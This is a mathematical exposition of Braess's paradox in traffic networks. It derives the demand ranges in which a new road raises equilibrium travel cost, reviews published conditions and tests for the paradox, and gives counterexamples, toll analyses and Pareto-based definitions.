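The determinant formula requires the link flows and demands to determine every route flow. Otherwise det K, or its equivalent for several O/D pairs, is zero and we can't divide by it. Nagurney's 2010 paper notes that this requirement can be met only if there are no more routes than links and O/D pairs combined. The practical networks that IMA cites have about ten thousand links, a million O/D pairs and a billion used routes, so they have roughly a thousand times too many routes.

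Hwang and Cho removed this restriction in 2015 by using a generalised inverse, a substitute for the ordinary inverse that exists for every matrix. If a system Ay = g has any solutions, they are

y = A⁻g + (I − A⁻A)k,

where A⁻ is the generalised inverse, I is the identity matrix and k is any column of numbers. In the equations for a new route, changing k moves traffic between routes but leaves the link flows and costs the same. In their version of Braess's network with extra drivers starting at b and c, the first solution puts −0.112 units on the new route from b, which is impossible. A different k puts 0.205 units there, and the costs don't change.

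They also proposed a test for links that create several new routes. It replaces m with the average of the columns for a pair's new routes. According to their theorem, if the resulting matrix is positive semidefinite, the cost falls for at least one pair that gains a route. But the average is correct only if a pair's new routes carry equal traffic or delay the old routes equally. Hwang and Cho introduce the equal split "without loss of generality", but it restricts the result.

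Opening two roads at once in Braess's network gives a counterexample. One road runs from b to c, and the other is a separate road from a to d with cost 90 + x. The new routes' columns are (10, 10) and (0, 0), which average (5, 5). The test matrix is [6, −5; −5, 6], which is positive definite, so by the theorem the cost should fall. At equilibrium, P1 and P2 carry 1.5 units each, P3 carries about 2.41 and the separate road about 0.59. All four routes cost about 90.6, up from 83. The test fails because it weights the two columns equally, while P3 carries about four times as much traffic as the separate road.

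Hwang and Cho also give a condition for the paradox to occur. If the test matrix H is negative semidefinite, meaning that x'Hx is never positive, the cost rises for at least one O/D pair that gains a route. Braess's network does not meet this condition, since x'Hx = 22 when x = (1, −1). With one O/D pair, one new route and separable costs, each diagonal entry of H is the sum of the cost slopes on the links of an old route that the new route does not use. A negative semidefinite matrix has no positive diagonal entries, so the condition requires the new route to include every link of the old routes where delay grows with traffic, which is rare.

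### Why derivatives miss a road that nobody uses yet

Sensitivity analysis estimates how an equilibrium responds to a small change in demand or costs, without solving for the new equilibrium. The usual method, from Tobin and Friesz's *Sensitivity Analysis for Equilibrium Network Flow* (1988), can show that an existing road does harm. Boyles and colleagues find that, with the new road open in Braess's network, the derivative of the equilibrium cost with respect to the road's fixed cost is −9/13, so making the road one minute slower would save every driver about 0.69 minutes.

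To apply the method to a proposed road, we could treat the road as if it already existed but cost so much that nobody used it. The derivative is then zero. At a demand of 6, for example, reducing the new road's fixed cost from 100 to 99 has no effect, because P3 still costs far more than the old routes. Trip times don't change until the fixed cost falls to 23, where an empty P3 costs 83, the same as the other two routes. Below that, each minute cut from the fixed cost adds 9/13 of a minute to everyone's trip, so reducing it from 23 to 10 adds the full 9 minutes.

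At exactly 23, there is no single derivative, because making the road faster changes the equilibrium cost and making it slower doesn't. Patriksson (2004), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Traffic Equilibria*, handles such points with directional derivatives, one for each direction. But Hwang and Cho point out that a proposed road usually starts with a cost above the equilibrium cost, like the road at 100, where the derivative is zero in both directions. *Sensitivity analysis of the perturbed utility stochastic traffic equilibrium* (2024) uses a different model of route choice, in which the equilibrium link flows have derivatives almost everywhere. Even in that model, a derivative describes only small changes, and opening a road can be a large one.

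## Pas and Principio's range of demand

The formulas of Steinberg and Zangwill and of Dafermos and Nagurney hold only while the same original routes stay in use, which depends on demand. Braess's network has three routes, so we can work through every combination that arises as demand grows. Pas and Principio (1997), in *Braess' Paradox: Some New Insights*, showed that the paradox occurs in this network only at intermediate levels of demand.

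Their result is for a symmetric version of the network. Links 1 and 5 have no fixed cost and a steep slope s. Links 2 and 4 have a fixed cost a and a gentle slope t. The new road has a fixed cost c and the same gentle slope t. (In this section, a and c are costs, not junctions.) If a is greater than c and s is greater than t, the paradox occurs exactly when

**2(a − c)/(3s + t) < Q < 2(a − c)/(s − t).**

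Braess's numbers are a = 50, c = 10, s = 10 and t = 1, so the range runs from 80/31 to 80/9, or about 2.58 to 8.89.

The idea of a critical range is older than this formula. Penchina (1997), in *Braess Paradox: Maximum Penalty in a Minimal Critical Network*, found ranges of flow that agree with theorems Marguerite Frank published in 1981.

### From low demand to high

Without the new road, traffic splits evenly between P1 and P2, and each trip costs a + (s + t)Q/2. With Braess's numbers, this is 50 + 5.5Q.

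When the new road is open and demand is low, everyone takes P3. All Q units of traffic then use links 1, 3 and 5, and each trip takes c + (2s + t)Q, or 10 + 21Q. A driver who switched to P1 would still share link 1 with everyone else but would have link 2 alone, so the trip would take a + sQ. Switching saves time only when demand exceeds (a − c)/(s + t), about 3.64.

In this first regime, a trip on the new road is 40 minutes shorter than a trip in the old network when demand is near zero, but each extra unit of demand adds 21 minutes to it instead of 5.5. The two travel times are equal when 10 + 21Q = 50 + 5.5Q, which gives the lower end of the range, 2.58. Between 2.58 and 3.64, every driver chooses the new road and has a longer trip than before it opened.

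Above 3.64, all three routes carry traffic. If h units take P3, each old route carries (Q − h)/2. Setting the cost of P1 equal to the cost of P3 gives

h = (2(a − c) − (s − t)Q)/(s + 3t),

which is (80 − 9Q)/13 in Braess's network, or 2 at a demand of 6. Each trip costs h(s − t)/2 more than it would without the road. That is 4.5 minutes per unit of traffic on the new road, the same figure as in Steinberg and Zangwill's formula. Since s is greater than t, the road does harm in this regime for as long as anyone uses it.

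Fewer drivers use the new road as demand grows, because P3 includes both steep links and each old route includes only one, so extra traffic slows P3 more than P1 or P2. The last driver leaves the new road when demand reaches 2(a − c)/(s − t), or 8.89, which is the upper end of the range. In the third regime, above 8.89, the road is empty and the travel time is 50 + 5.5Q again.

Nagurney, Parkes and Daniele (2007) found the same limits in *The Internet, Evolutionary Variational Inequalities, and the Time-Dependent Braess Paradox*, where demand rises steadily and traffic reaches a new equilibrium at every moment. In this model, the same road can shorten trips early in the rush hour, lengthen them as traffic builds up and carry no traffic at the peak. Their printed formula for the flow on P3 is correct at a demand of 6, but at 8.89 it gives 0.375 units when the flow should be zero.

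### How much the cost changes

| Demand | Routes in use with the road | Cost without the road | Cost with the road | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P3 | 55.5 | 31 | −24.5 |
| 2 | P3 | 61 | 52 | −9 |
| 2.58 | P3 | 64.2 | 64.2 | 0 |
| 3.64 | P3 | 70 | 86.4 | +16.4 |
| 6 | P1, P2, P3 | 83 | 92 | +9 |
| 8 | P1, P2, P3 | 94 | 96.8 | +2.8 |
| 8.89 | P1, P2 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 0 |

Above a demand of 8.89, the change stays at zero. The increase in each driver's travel time is greatest at a demand of 3.64, above which some drivers return to the old routes. At Braess's demand of 6, the increase is a little over half as large. In general, the largest increase is (a − c)(s − t)/(2(s + t)), so it is always less than half of a − c, the fixed travel time that a driver saves by taking the new route.

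Both ends of the range are proportional to that saving. If the new road had no fixed cost, the saving would be 50 instead of 40, and the range would run from 3.23 to 11.11. The faster road would help drivers up to a higher level of demand, but then do harm over a wider range.

The upper end is always at least three times the lower end, and the range gets wider as the two slopes get closer. The harm can still be small when the range is wide. If t were 9 instead of 1, the paradox would occur at any demand between about 2.05 and 80, but the largest increase in travel time would be about one minute.

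At the other extreme, where t is zero, Zverovich and Avineri analyse an example by the economists Arnott and Small. Links 1 and 5 take 0.01 minutes per car, links 2 and 4 always take 15 minutes, and the new road always takes 7.5. The paradox occurs between 500 and 1,500 cars. In a similar example, the documentation for the software package paminco describes the links whose travel times rise steeply with traffic as bridges and the constant ones as motorways.

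With 1,000 cars, trips take 20 minutes without the new road and 22.5 with it. Trips with the new road take 22.5 minutes at any demand from 750 to 1,500 cars. While all three routes are in use, a driver who has crossed the first bridge can either take the motorway for 15 minutes or take the new road for 7.5 minutes and then cross the second bridge. Both options must take the same time, so the second bridge takes 7.5 minutes, and each bridge carries 750 cars throughout this range. As demand rises, traffic shifts from the new road to the motorways, until the new road is empty at 1,500 cars.

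### Tolls equal to marginal cost

Pas and Principio also considered tolls that charge drivers for the delay they cause others. They found that a new road may not reduce total travel time even with these tolls, but in other cases it does, as long as the tolls are in place.

These tolls lead drivers to the system optimum, so with correct tolls the worst outcome is a road that nobody uses.

With tolls, the new road in Braess's network is useful only at demands below 4.44, half the upper end of the range. The toll on a link with an affine cost is its slope times its flow, so drivers respond as if every slope were doubled. Doubling all the slopes halves every demand at which the set of used routes changes, so the new road empties at 4.44 instead of 8.89. This is why the road stayed empty under the tolls in the earlier example, where demand was 6.

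At a demand of 3, the tolls turn a harmful road into a useful one:

| Network at demand 3 | Total travel time |
|---|---|
| Without the new road | 199.5 |
| With the new road, no tolls | 219 |
| With the new road and tolls | 193 |

Without tolls, everyone takes P3 and spends 73 minutes travelling. With tolls, one unit of traffic takes each route. A trip on P3 then takes 51 minutes and has a toll worth 41 minutes, while a trip on either old route takes 71 minutes and has a toll worth 21. Each driver's time and toll together are therefore equivalent to 92 minutes. Drivers benefit from the time saved only if they get the toll revenue back in some form.

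### When the number of trips can change

Pas and Principio assume that the number of trips stays the same when the road opens. Levinson (2026), in *Braess's Paradox Implies Reduced Demand*, lets it vary in Braess's network. In the main example, demand is 6 when trips cost nothing and falls linearly to zero as the cost rises to 180. The new road raises the equilibrium cost from 70.14 to 80 and reduces demand from 3.66 to 3.33. The drop in demand limits the rise in cost but can't cancel it, because at the old cost everyone who had stopped travelling would travel again.

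The same reasoning shows that the range still applies if Q is the demand before the road opens. Levinson tested 143 demand curves and found that the road raised the cost for 97 of them. Those are exactly the curves whose demand without the road lies between 2.58 and 8.89. Levinson reports that demand rose for the other 46. But for four of these, demand is already above 8.89 without the road, so the new road should stay empty and demand shouldn't change.

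### Arbitrary affine costs

Zverovich and Avineri consider the symmetry in Pas and Principio's network uncommon in practice, because roads differ in length and other characteristics. They extended the result to a network whose five links can each have any affine cost.

Let a₁ to a₅ be the fixed costs of the links and s₁ to s₅ their slopes. The fixed costs enter the result through two savings:

- v = a₄ − a₁ − a₃, the fixed cost saved by travelling from the origin to junction c through b instead of directly
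- w = a₂ − a₃ − a₅, the fixed cost saved by travelling from b to the destination through c instead of directly

Both savings are 40 in Braess's network. In an asymmetric network, one of them can be negative even if the new road attracts traffic.

The paradox can occur in four cases, which differ in the routes drivers use with the new road: all three routes, P3 alone, P3 and P2, or P3 and P1. For each case, Zverovich and Avineri give a combination of slopes that must be positive and an interval in which demand must lie.

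The most important of these combinations is

**B₁ = s₁s₅ − s₂s₄,**

the same difference of products that decides whether the new road does harm while all three routes are in use. The new road carries traffic in this case only if

QB₁ < w(s₁ + s₄) + v(s₂ + s₅).

If B₁ is positive, dividing by it gives the upper end of the range. With Braess's numbers, that is 880/99, or 8.89.

If B₁ is positive, therefore, traffic on the new road raises everyone's cost, but extra demand drives traffic off the road. This is why the harm in a four-junction network ends once demand is high enough. If B₁ is negative, traffic on the new road lowers everyone's cost, and extra demand brings more traffic to it.

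The lower end usually comes from the case in which everyone takes P3. Harm then starts when demand exceeds

(w(s₄ + s₅) + v(s₁ + s₂))/B₂,

where B₂ is (s₁ + s₃ + s₅) times the sum of the four old slopes, minus (s₁ + s₂)(s₄ + s₅). The slope of the new road, s₃, appears here but not in the formula for the upper end. If the new road in Braess's network had a slope of 10 instead of 1, the paradox would begin at a demand of about 1.63 instead of 2.58, and it would still end at 8.89. At the upper end the road is nearly empty, so its slope makes no difference.

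### An asymmetric example

Zverovich and Avineri work through a network with these costs:

| Link | Cost at flow x |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + 30x |
| 2 | 36 + 32x |
| 3 (the new road) | 6 + 3x |
| 4 | 40 + 8x |
| 5 | 2 + 19x |

Here v is 32, w is 28 and B₁ is 30 × 19 − 32 × 8 = 314. The upper end of the range is (28 × 38 + 32 × 51)/314, or 8.59. B₂ is 2,954, so the lower end is (28 × 27 + 32 × 62)/2,954, or 0.93.

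Between these limits, three of the four cases occur in turn as demand rises. Everyone takes P3 until demand reaches 0.97. Some drivers then return to P2, and when demand reaches 1.31, others return to P1. The fourth case, in which drivers use only P1 and P3, does not occur.

| Demand | Routes in use with the road | Cost without the road | Cost with the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | P3 | 50.2 | 36.0 |
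| 1.31 | P2, P3 | 65.4 | 69.1 |
| 5 | P1, P2, P3 | 134.8 | 136.6 |
| 10 | P1, P2 | 228.9 | 228.9 |

The road saves about 14 minutes at a demand of 0.5. The largest increase in travel time, at a demand of 1.31, is less than 4 minutes, and at a demand of 5 the road adds just over 1% to each trip. The paradox occurs at most of the demands at which anyone uses this road, but the harm is small over most of that range.

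### Whether any demand produces the paradox

A planner may want to know whether a road could do harm at any level of demand. Moreira and Zverovich state the condition for this as three inequalities, which must all hold:

- s₁s₅ > s₂s₄
- s₁w + s₂v > 0
- s₄w + s₅v > 0

The first requires B₁ to be positive. If it is, the other two together mean that the new route must be quicker than the old routes at the demand where the second of them comes into use. At any lower demand, only one old route carries traffic and the new road can't do harm. As demand rises further, the new route becomes less attractive relative to the old ones, so if it isn't quicker at that demand, it won't be at any higher one. In the example above, P2 comes into use at a demand of only 0.06, when P1 takes 42 minutes and the new route takes about 12.

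If B₁ is zero or negative, the paradox cannot occur at any level of demand, whatever the fixed costs or the properties of the new road. Checking this requires only the slopes of the four old links.

### Roads that change nothing

When demand is above this range, the new road doesn't affect travel costs. Zverovich and Avineri call it a "pseudo-paradox" when the equilibrium cost is the same with and without the new road over an interval of demand. They require an interval to exclude single points, such as a demand of 2.58 in Braess's network, where the road's effect changes from helpful to harmful. They credit the term to Sheffi, who used it for the Braess paradox itself and similar effects. They think new roads more often leave travel costs unchanged than raise them.

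Often the reason is that nobody uses the road. This happens in Braess's network at demands above 8.89 and in the asymmetric example at demands above 8.59. It happens at every demand if links 1 and 4 have the same cost function and so do links 2 and 5. In travel time, junctions b and c are then equally far from the origin and equally far from the destination, so a road between them saves nobody any time.

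A new road can also carry heavy traffic without changing travel times, if B₁ is zero. This happens in Hwang and Cho's version of Braess's network, where links 1 and 5 have costs of x instead of 10x. All the slopes are 1, so B₁ is 1 − 1 = 0. At any demand above 20, exactly 20 units use the new road and every trip takes as long as it did before. At a demand of 30, two-thirds of the drivers take the new road, and all trips last 80 minutes with or without it. Someone who looked only at a traffic count could wrongly conclude that the road had helped.

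### The inputs

To calculate the range and check whether demand lies inside it, we need five fixed costs, five slopes and the demand. Pas and Principio's symmetry reduces these eleven numbers to five: a, c, s, t and Q. In both cases the inputs fully specify the network and its demand, so the method requires as much information as solving for the two equilibria directly. Its advantage is that one calculation covers every demand. For Braess's network, if the costs are exact, we can conclude that the new road does harm just from knowing that demand is between 4 and 8.

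Zverovich and Avineri allow each of the five links to represent a chain of roads, whose fixed costs and slopes they add together. In their asymmetric example, they reduce a network of eleven links to five this way. They also allow outside traffic on part of the network, as long as its volume and route stay fixed. On a link with slope s, f units of outside traffic add sf to the fixed cost.

The fixed costs in the formula can therefore depend on other people's trips. Suppose 2 units of outside traffic use link 1 in Braess's network and 2 more use link 5. Each link then takes 20 minutes before any driver from a to d enters it, and both savings, v and w, fall from 40 to 20. The range shrinks to 1.29 to 4.44. At a demand of 6, the old routes take 103 minutes and an empty P3 would take 110, so nobody uses the new road. The paradox disappears even though the roads and the demand from a to d have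 not changed.

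## Demand ranges in larger networks

In Braess's network, the new road shortens trips at low demand, lengthens them at intermediate demand and carries no traffic at high demand. In larger networks with one O/D pair and separable affine costs, a road that lengthens trips at some demand also shortens them at some lower demand, and the harm ends at some higher demand. But the road can come back into use after it empties, and it can lengthen trips in more than one range of demand.

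### The demand at which a harmful route empties

Nagurney's 2010 theorem gives the extra demand needed to empty a harmful new route. The equations resemble Steinberg and Zangwill's for adding a route, except that demand now changes. When demand rises by ΔQ, all used routes must still cost the same, and the changes in their flows must add up to ΔQ. If the new route carries h units at the start, it empties when

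**−h = (det N / det D) × ΔQ.**

D lists how much one more unit of traffic on each route delays every route, including the new one. It also has an extra row and column of ones, with a zero in the corner, to keep costs equal and make the flows add up. N is the same matrix with the new route's column replaced by zeros and a single 1 at the bottom. For Braess's network,

N = [11, 0, 0, 1; 0, 11, 0, 1; 10, 10, 0, 1; 1, 1, 1, 0]

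D = [11, 0, 10, 1; 0, 11, 10, 1; 10, 10, 21, 1; 1, 1, 1, 0].

The determinants are 99 and −143. At a demand of 6 the new route carries 2 units, so it empties when −2 = (99/−143) × ΔQ, which gives ΔQ = 2 8/9. The demand is then 8 8/9, the upper end of Pas and Principio's range.

We can get the same answer from the opening-day travel times. At a demand of 6, P3 takes 13 minutes less than the old routes. If nobody uses the new road, each extra unit of demand adds 5.5 minutes to the old routes and 10 minutes to P3, because half a unit goes onto link 1 and half onto link 5. The gap therefore shrinks by 4.5 minutes per unit and closes when demand has risen by 2 8/9 units, to 8 8/9.

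Each unit of traffic on the new road also adds 4.5 minutes to everyone's trip. The two figures are always equal when costs are separable and the set of old routes in use doesn't change. A road that raises costs therefore becomes less attractive as demand grows.

### What the theorem requires

In the abstract, Nagurney claims the result for "any network in which the Braess Paradox originally occurs", but the proof covers only networks where every route carries traffic both before and after the change in demand. In Braess's network at a demand of 3, the paradox occurs but all 3 units take P3. The formula then gives about 7.33 as the demand at which P3 empties, but P3 still carries about 1.08 units at that demand.

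To apply the theorem, we must also know a demand at which the paradox occurs and how much traffic the new route carries at that demand. We can then use the formula to find the demand at which the harm ends, but not to determine whether a proposed road would cause harm.

Nagurney also states the theorem for non-separable costs, but it can fail when links delay each other unequally. Whether a new route does harm depends on how much its traffic delays the old routes, while whether it loses traffic as demand grows depends on how much traffic on the old routes delays it. The proof treats doing harm and losing traffic as equivalent, which is correct only if the delays are symmetric.

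For a counterexample, keep the layout of Braess's network and change the costs:

- Links 1 and 5 cost 10x.
- Links 2 and 4 cost 50 + 10x, plus 10 minutes for each unit of traffic on link 1 (for link 2) or link 5 (for link 4).
- The new road costs 10 + 15x.

These costs are strongly monotone, so there is only one equilibrium, and all three routes carry traffic at any demand above 2.67.

| Demand | Traffic on the new road | Cost without the road | Cost with the road |
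|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 170 | 190 |
| 16 | 6 | 290 | 320 |

The new road raises the travel cost at every demand above 2, and the increase grows with demand. Each extra unit of demand puts another quarter of a unit on the road. Levinson describes the 2010 result more cautiously, as showing that the paradox can disappear at higher demand.

### When an empty road fills up again

Even with separable costs, a road that loses all its traffic as demand grows may be used again at higher demand. Verbree and Cherukuri study networks with one O/D pair and separable affine costs. In these networks, the equilibrium cost is a piecewise linear function of demand with a finite number of pieces. Each piece has a different set of used routes, but an individual route can go out of use and return on a later piece.

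This happens in their example with three old routes, A, B and C, and a free link that creates a fourth:

| Demand | Routes in use with the new link | Effect of the link on cost |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.44 | New route | Lowers it |
| 0.44 to 0.5 | New route | Raises it |
| 0.5 to 3.5 | A, B, new route | Raises it |
| 3.5 to 3.89 | A, B | None |
| 3.89 to 6 | A, B, C | None |
| Above 6 | A, B, C, new route | Lowers it |

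Nagurney's formula correctly predicts that the new route empties at a demand of 3.5. The route carries a quarter of a unit of traffic at a demand of 2 and loses a sixth of a unit for each extra unit of demand. But drivers start using C at a demand of 3.89, and it takes nearly half of the extra traffic. From then on, travel time rises more slowly on the new route than on the old ones as demand grows, and drivers return to the new route at a demand of 6, though they gain very little.

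### Two harmful ranges

The link in that example does harm over only one range of demand. Moreira and Zverovich likewise describe the single intermediate range as a result about Braess's network. A larger network can have two such ranges, for example when a second road is added beside each of Braess's four old links. The added roads beside links 1 and 5 take 45 + 0.5x minutes, and those beside links 2 and 4 always take 70 minutes. Braess's new road from b to c still takes 10 + x minutes.

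| Demand | Cost without the new road | Cost with the new road | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.0 | 52.0 | −9.0 |
| 6 | 83.0 | 92.0 | +9.0 |
| 10 | 100.2 | 100.2 | 0 |
| 30 | 115.0 | 114.2 | −0.8 |
| 48 | 124.3 | 125.4 | +1.1 |
| 80 | 131.9 | 131.9 | 0 |

The first harmful range is the familiar one, from 2.58 to 8.89, because drivers don't use the extra roads at those demands. At a demand of 9, they start using the roads beside links 1 and 5. After that, one more unit of traffic from a to b, or from c to d, adds less than half a minute to that part of the trip, compared with a full minute on links 2 and 4. Extra demand now makes the new road more attractive. From a demand of about 10.9, the new road carries traffic again, and this time it shortens trips.

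Once demand passes 40, the 70-minute roads keep the long parts of the trip from getting any slower, while the short parts continue to slow. The new road becomes harmful again at a demand of about 42.5 and stays harmful until drivers stop using it at 72. This second range is much wider than the first, but the harm in it never exceeds about 1.2 minutes. One could build networks with three or more harmful ranges in the same way.

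A road that does harm at one level of demand but not at a higher level may therefore do harm again if demand rises further.

### Why help comes first and harm ends

Verbree and Cherukuri prove that any set of added routes that raises the equilibrium cost at one demand must lower it at some smaller demand. Their proof uses the minimisation problem that the equilibrium solves. When demand rises slightly, the minimum rises by the equilibrium cost times the extra demand, so the minimum at any demand is the area under the curve of equilibrium cost from zero to that demand. Adding routes can't increase this area, because drivers could leave them empty. Any increase in cost at one demand must therefore be offset by a decrease at smaller demands.

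The savings from a new road, added up from zero demand, are therefore at least as large as the harm added up over the same range. The two are equal if nobody uses the road at the highest demand in the range. In Braess's network, the area between the cost curves with and without the road is about 51.6 both for demands from 0 to 2.58, where the road helps, and for demands from 2.58 to 8.89, where it does harm.

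This comparison gives every level of demand the same weight, although more people travel when demand is high. Verbree and Cherukuri also weight each level by the number of travellers. With this weighting, the road does more harm than good over a range of demand that ends where the road is unnecessary, unless it is unnecessary throughout the range. If every demand from 0 to 8.89 were equally common in Braess's network, the new road would increase total travel time by about 6.6%.

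The same areas show why the harm must end as demand grows. With affine costs, both cost curves become straight lines at high enough demand, so if the road raised the cost at every demand beyond some point, the accumulated harm would eventually exceed the accumulated savings, which is impossible. Verbree and Cherukuri conclude that every such network has a level of demand above which no set of routes does harm. The road may still carry traffic at that level, as it does in their example. The argument doesn't apply to the earlier counterexample with unequal delays, because that network has no such minimisation problem. Verbree and Cherukuri leave networks with several O/D pairs and general cost functions to future work.

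### Detecting harm from the cost curve

The areas also give a test for whether a set of routes raises the cost. If the set is unnecessary at some demand, meaning that traffic can reach equilibrium without it, then either it is unnecessary at every lower demand or it raises the cost at some lower demand. In Braess's network, P3 carries traffic at a demand of 2 and none at 10, so it must raise the cost at some demand below 10.

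Verbree and Cherukuri point out two drawbacks of the test. Finding that routes are unnecessary at one demand does not show whether they are harmful or merely superfluous, nor whether they cause harm at that demand. The test can also miss harmful routes, because some never become unnecessary.

Their other tests use the slope of the cost curve with all the routes open. If the slope increases where two straight pieces of the curve meet, removing some routes would lower the cost at every demand on the earlier piece. With the new road open in Braess's network, the slope rises from 2.38 to 5.5 at a demand of 8.89. The earlier piece starts at 3.64, so the test detects the paradox from 3.64 to 8.89 but misses the part of the range below 3.64.

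Extending the last piece of the cost curve back to lower demands can reveal more of the range in which the paradox occurs. The paradox occurs at any demand where the actual cost is above this extended line. In Braess's network the line is 50 + 5.5Q, and the actual cost is above it for demands from 2.58 to 8.89, which is the whole range.

We can find this line without tracing the rest of the curve. Its slope is the equilibrium route cost for one unit of demand when fixed costs are ignored. In Braess's network, half a unit takes each old route, so the slope is 5.5. The line's value at zero demand is the average fixed cost for that split of the traffic, which is 50 here. If several splits give the same route costs, we use the one with the lowest average fixed cost.

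A third test requires checking only one level of demand. If any small increase in demand must reduce the traffic on some route, the paradox occurs at that demand. For example, when demand is between 3.64 and 8.89, each extra unit reduces the traffic on P3 by 9/13 of a unit.

These tests show that removing some set of routes would help, but not which set. They can also miss the paradox. In one of Verbree and Cherukuri's examples, junctions b and c merge into one, and forbidding drivers to go from one congestible link to the other lowers the cost over a range of demand. But the slope of the cost curve never increases, so the tests don't detect the paradox. Verbree and Cherukuri's complete condition compares the actual cost with the last line of every network left after removing some routes. The number of these networks roughly doubles with each additional route, so checking them all quickly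 becomes impractical.

### Grids, where an empty road stays empty

In the rectangular grids studied in *Braess' Paradox in Uniform Affine Grid Networks*, a harmful road can't come back into use. Before the new road opens, every old road carries traffic at every demand, always in the same proportions, so no reserve route like C can change the pattern at higher demand.

For a new road that could do harm, the saving from taking it therefore shrinks at a constant rate as demand grows. The road carries traffic only when demand is below F/v, where F is the fixed cost that a driver saves by taking the road and v is the amount by which each unit of demand reduces that saving. The limit of 40/4.5 in Braess's network has the same form.

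When demand is just below F/v, the new road carries little traffic, all old roads remain in use, and the paradox is certain to occur. At lower demands, the new road may leave some old roads unused, and the paper's formula then can't confirm the paradox.

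## Hagstrom and Abrams's comparison with all other flows

The conditions in the previous sections are based on comparing a network with and without a new road. Hagstrom and Abrams's *Characterizing Braess's Paradox for Traffic Networks* (2001) instead compares the equilibrium with every other way of sending the same traffic through the same network. According to secondary accounts, their version of the paradox occurs when some other flow would be a Pareto improvement, meaning that it would lower the cost for some travellers and raise it for none. This definition doesn't involve a new road, so it also applies to a network that nobody plans to change.

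Verbree and Cherukuri describe the 2001 condition as necessary and sufficient, and as based on properties of the solutions of a minimisation problem.

### The comparison as a minimisation problem

Here is one way to write the comparison as a minimisation problem. With one O/D pair, every driver has the same equilibrium cost, E. Let hᵣ be the flow on route r, and let Cᵣ be the cost of that route, which depends on all the flows. We look for the flows that minimise the total cost,

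**Σ hᵣCᵣ,**

subject to three requirements:

- The flows add up to the demand, Q.
- No flow is negative.
- For every route r, hᵣ(Cᵣ − E) ≤ 0.

The last requirement means that a route can carry traffic only if it costs E or less, so no driver is worse off than at equilibrium. The equilibrium flow meets all three requirements and has a total cost of QE. If the minimum total cost is below QE, some drivers gain and none lose, so the paradox occurs under the Pareto definition. If the minimum equals QE, no flow helps some drivers without hurting others. With several O/D pairs, each pair has its own E, and the sum of each pair's demand times its E replaces QE.

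Without the last requirement, the solution would be the system optimum, which can make some drivers worse off to help others. The requirement also makes the problem harder to solve, because it applies only to routes that carry traffic. With separable affine costs, we can choose a list of routes, require each to cost E or less, and solve a convex problem, but we may have to repeat this for every possible list.

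We can often avoid this by calculating the system optimum first. If it has a lower total cost than the equilibrium and none of its used routes costs more than E, it is a Pareto improvement. Either way, we need the whole instance and its equilibrium, so the comparison requires at least as much information as testing one road directly.

### The same range in Braess's network

At a demand of 6 in Braess's network, the flow with the lowest total travel cost (the system optimum) leaves the new road empty. Each driver's travel cost is 83 instead of the 92 at equilibrium, so the system optimum is a Pareto improvement.

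The Pareto definition gives the same range of demand as before, 2.58 to 8.89. If a flow uses both P1 and P2, their average cost is 50 + 5.5Q plus 4.5 minutes for each unit on P3. If it uses only one of them, that route costs more than this average. In either case, some driver has a cost of at least 50 + 5.5Q, which is the equilibrium cost without the new road. A flow that uses P1 or P2 can therefore be a Pareto improvement only if the equilibrium cost with the road is higher than 50 + 5.5Q, which is exactly when Pas and Principio's paradox occurs. The only other flow puts everyone on P3. It is never an improvement, because it is already the equilibrium at low demand and costs more than the equilibrium when demand is higher.

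The best flow doesn't always leave the new road empty, however:

| Demand | Total cost at equilibrium | Total with the road closed | Lowest total | Lowest total if nobody may lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 104 | 122 | 103.4 | 104 |
| 3 | 219 | 199.5 | 193 | 193 |
| 6 | 552 | 498 | 498 | 498 |
| 10 | 1,050 | 1,050 | 1,050 | 1,050 |

At a demand of 3, the best flow puts one unit on each route, as the tolls did in the earlier example. It saves more total time than closing the road does, and every trip is still shorter than the 73 minutes at equilibrium.

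At a demand of 2, total travel time at equilibrium is slightly above the minimum, but no other flow is a Pareto improvement. To reach the minimum, about 0.31 units of traffic would have to take the old routes, where trips would last 68.6 minutes instead of 52. If drivers took turns on the slow routes, each driver's average over many days would fall slightly, to 51.7 minutes. Hagstrom and Abrams's definition would therefore find a paradox if it applied to these averages instead of single trips.

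### Two parallel roads

In Braess's network, the flow that shows the paradox is one that drivers would return to if the added road closed. Not every Pareto improvement has this property. Suppose one unit of traffic can take either of two parallel roads, one with a constant cost of 1 and one with a cost equal to x, the amount of traffic on it. At equilibrium, everyone takes the second road, and each driver's cost is 1.

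If half the drivers moved to the first road, their travel cost would still be 1, while the other half's would fall to 0.5. Some drivers would gain and none would lose, so the paradox occurs under the Pareto definition. But neither road causes the paradox under the definition adopted at the start, because closing either one would leave everyone's travel cost at 1.

The total cost in this example is 1 at equilibrium and 0.75 when the traffic splits evenly, a ratio of 4/3. According to *Network Topology and the Efficiency of Equilibrium*, this is the highest ratio possible in any network with affine costs. A toll of 0.5 on the second road would produce the even split, but drivers on that road would then face a cost of 1, including the toll. The whole gain of 0.25 would go to whoever collects the tolls.

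Boyles and colleagues use two roads of this kind to explain the Knight–Pigou–Downs paradox, in which improving a road doesn't shorten anyone's trip. For example, suppose the demand is 2 instead of 1, so that each road carries one unit and has a travel time of 1. If engineers reduce the second road's travel time from x to 2x/3, drivers move there until it carries 1.5 units and its travel time is 1 again. Boyles and colleagues point out that some drivers would save time if everyone had to stay on their old routes. Here, trips on the improved road would take 2/3, and trips on the other road would still take 1. That flow is a Pareto improvement on the new equilibrium, although improving the road didn't lengthen anyone's trip.

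These examples require the first road's cost to be exactly constant. If it were 1 + 0.01x, drivers who moved there in the original example would have a cost slightly above 1, and the Pareto improvement would disappear. With parallel roads whose costs all strictly increase, no flow can help some drivers without harming others. Any change in the flows puts more traffic on at least one road, and the cost on that road then exceeds the equilibrium cost.

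### Inefficient equilibria that no closure can cure

Milchtaich's paper separates two problems that the Pareto definition combines. It calls an equilibrium inefficient if another flow would reduce the cost for all users. It uses "Braess's paradox" only for cases where raising the cost of some links, or in the extreme case closing them, would lower the equilibrium cost.

The paper illustrates the difference with visitors who spend a weekend in a seaside town. Each day they choose between the North Beach, which costs 2x if a fraction x of them go there, and the more distant South Beach, which costs 2 + x. The network is a pair of parallel links for Saturday followed by another pair for Sunday.

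At equilibrium, everyone goes to the North Beach on both days, at a total cost of 4 per person. If half went to the South Beach on Saturday and the other half on Sunday, each person's cost would be 1 on one day and 2.5 on the other, for a total of 3.5. Unlike in the example with costs of 1 and x, costs here are strictly increasing and everyone gains half a unit, so small changes in the cost functions don't reverse the result.

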